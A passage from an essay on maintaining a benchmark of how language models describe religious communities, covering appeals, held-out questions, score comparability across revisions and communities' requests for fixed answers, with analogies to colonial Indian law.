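Public appeals give a say to people whom the tester didn't think to recruit, but they favour those with time and money. In colonial India, repeated appeals and adjournments could ruin the poorer party. Online, opponents of the Ahmadis could send thousands of demands that a benchmark stop describing them as people who consider themselves Muslims. The tester should decide appeals on the evidence, not the number of signatures. She should also accept recorded interviews and observed practice, so that a community without books doesn't face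 the burden of proof that the Privy Council imposed.

Held-out questions, which the tester keeps secret from developers, show whether a model has learned more than the published answers. FaithfulWeights passed that kind of check, but the unseen half of its scenarios came from the same modules as the training half, so both halves shared any bias in the guidance. Better held-out questions would come from people who had no part in the guidance. In the example about meat, a few secret questions from Bengali Hindus would expose a model that had learned to call every Hindu vegetarian.

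### Keeping scores comparable

Every revision to the reference answers makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose model A scores 72 in 2026 and model B scores 75 in 2027, after the tester has corrected some reference answers. If A's old replies score 76 against the corrected answers, B is slightly worse than A despite its higher original score.

Rescoring old replies takes little work because the tester doesn't have to run the old models again. When Kadous and colleagues changed how they sent replies to one of their judges, they scored 2,597 replies both ways and found a correlation of 0.949, so the change made little difference. They also froze the FaithfulBench scenarios as they stood on 4 September 2026, and all their published results refer to that version even if the live one changes.

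A tester could publish one fixed version a year and collect corrections in between. She should act on serious mistakes sooner, particularly if developers are training on the answers. She could withdraw a disputed question immediately and recalculate every model's score without it. If this changes the ranking, she should tell readers that it depended on one question.

### When a community wants a fixed answer

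A Catholic bishop might object that the Church has already settled what it teaches about the bread and wine, and that a page of appeals and dissents would only confuse people. He is right about a sentence that begins "The Catholic Church teaches". An expiry date on that sentence means only that someone checks whether the Church has changed its text, as it did on the death penalty in 2018.

Small communities may have another reason to want one approved answer. If outsiders have often misrepresented a group, a published list of its internal disagreements could give its opponents something to quote. The tester could let validators dissent anonymously, or publish only how many dissented and on what subject, but she shouldn't report unanimous approval when there was none.

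A group's request to have its statement adopted is harder to grant when nobody has the authority to speak for the whole community. Hastings could find pandits willing to state Hindu law, but they didn't represent the castes and regions that followed other rules. If a Hindu organisation now asks a tester to adopt its statement on meat, she can include it under the organisation's name, but she would need evidence from other Hindus before presenting it as what "Hindus believe".
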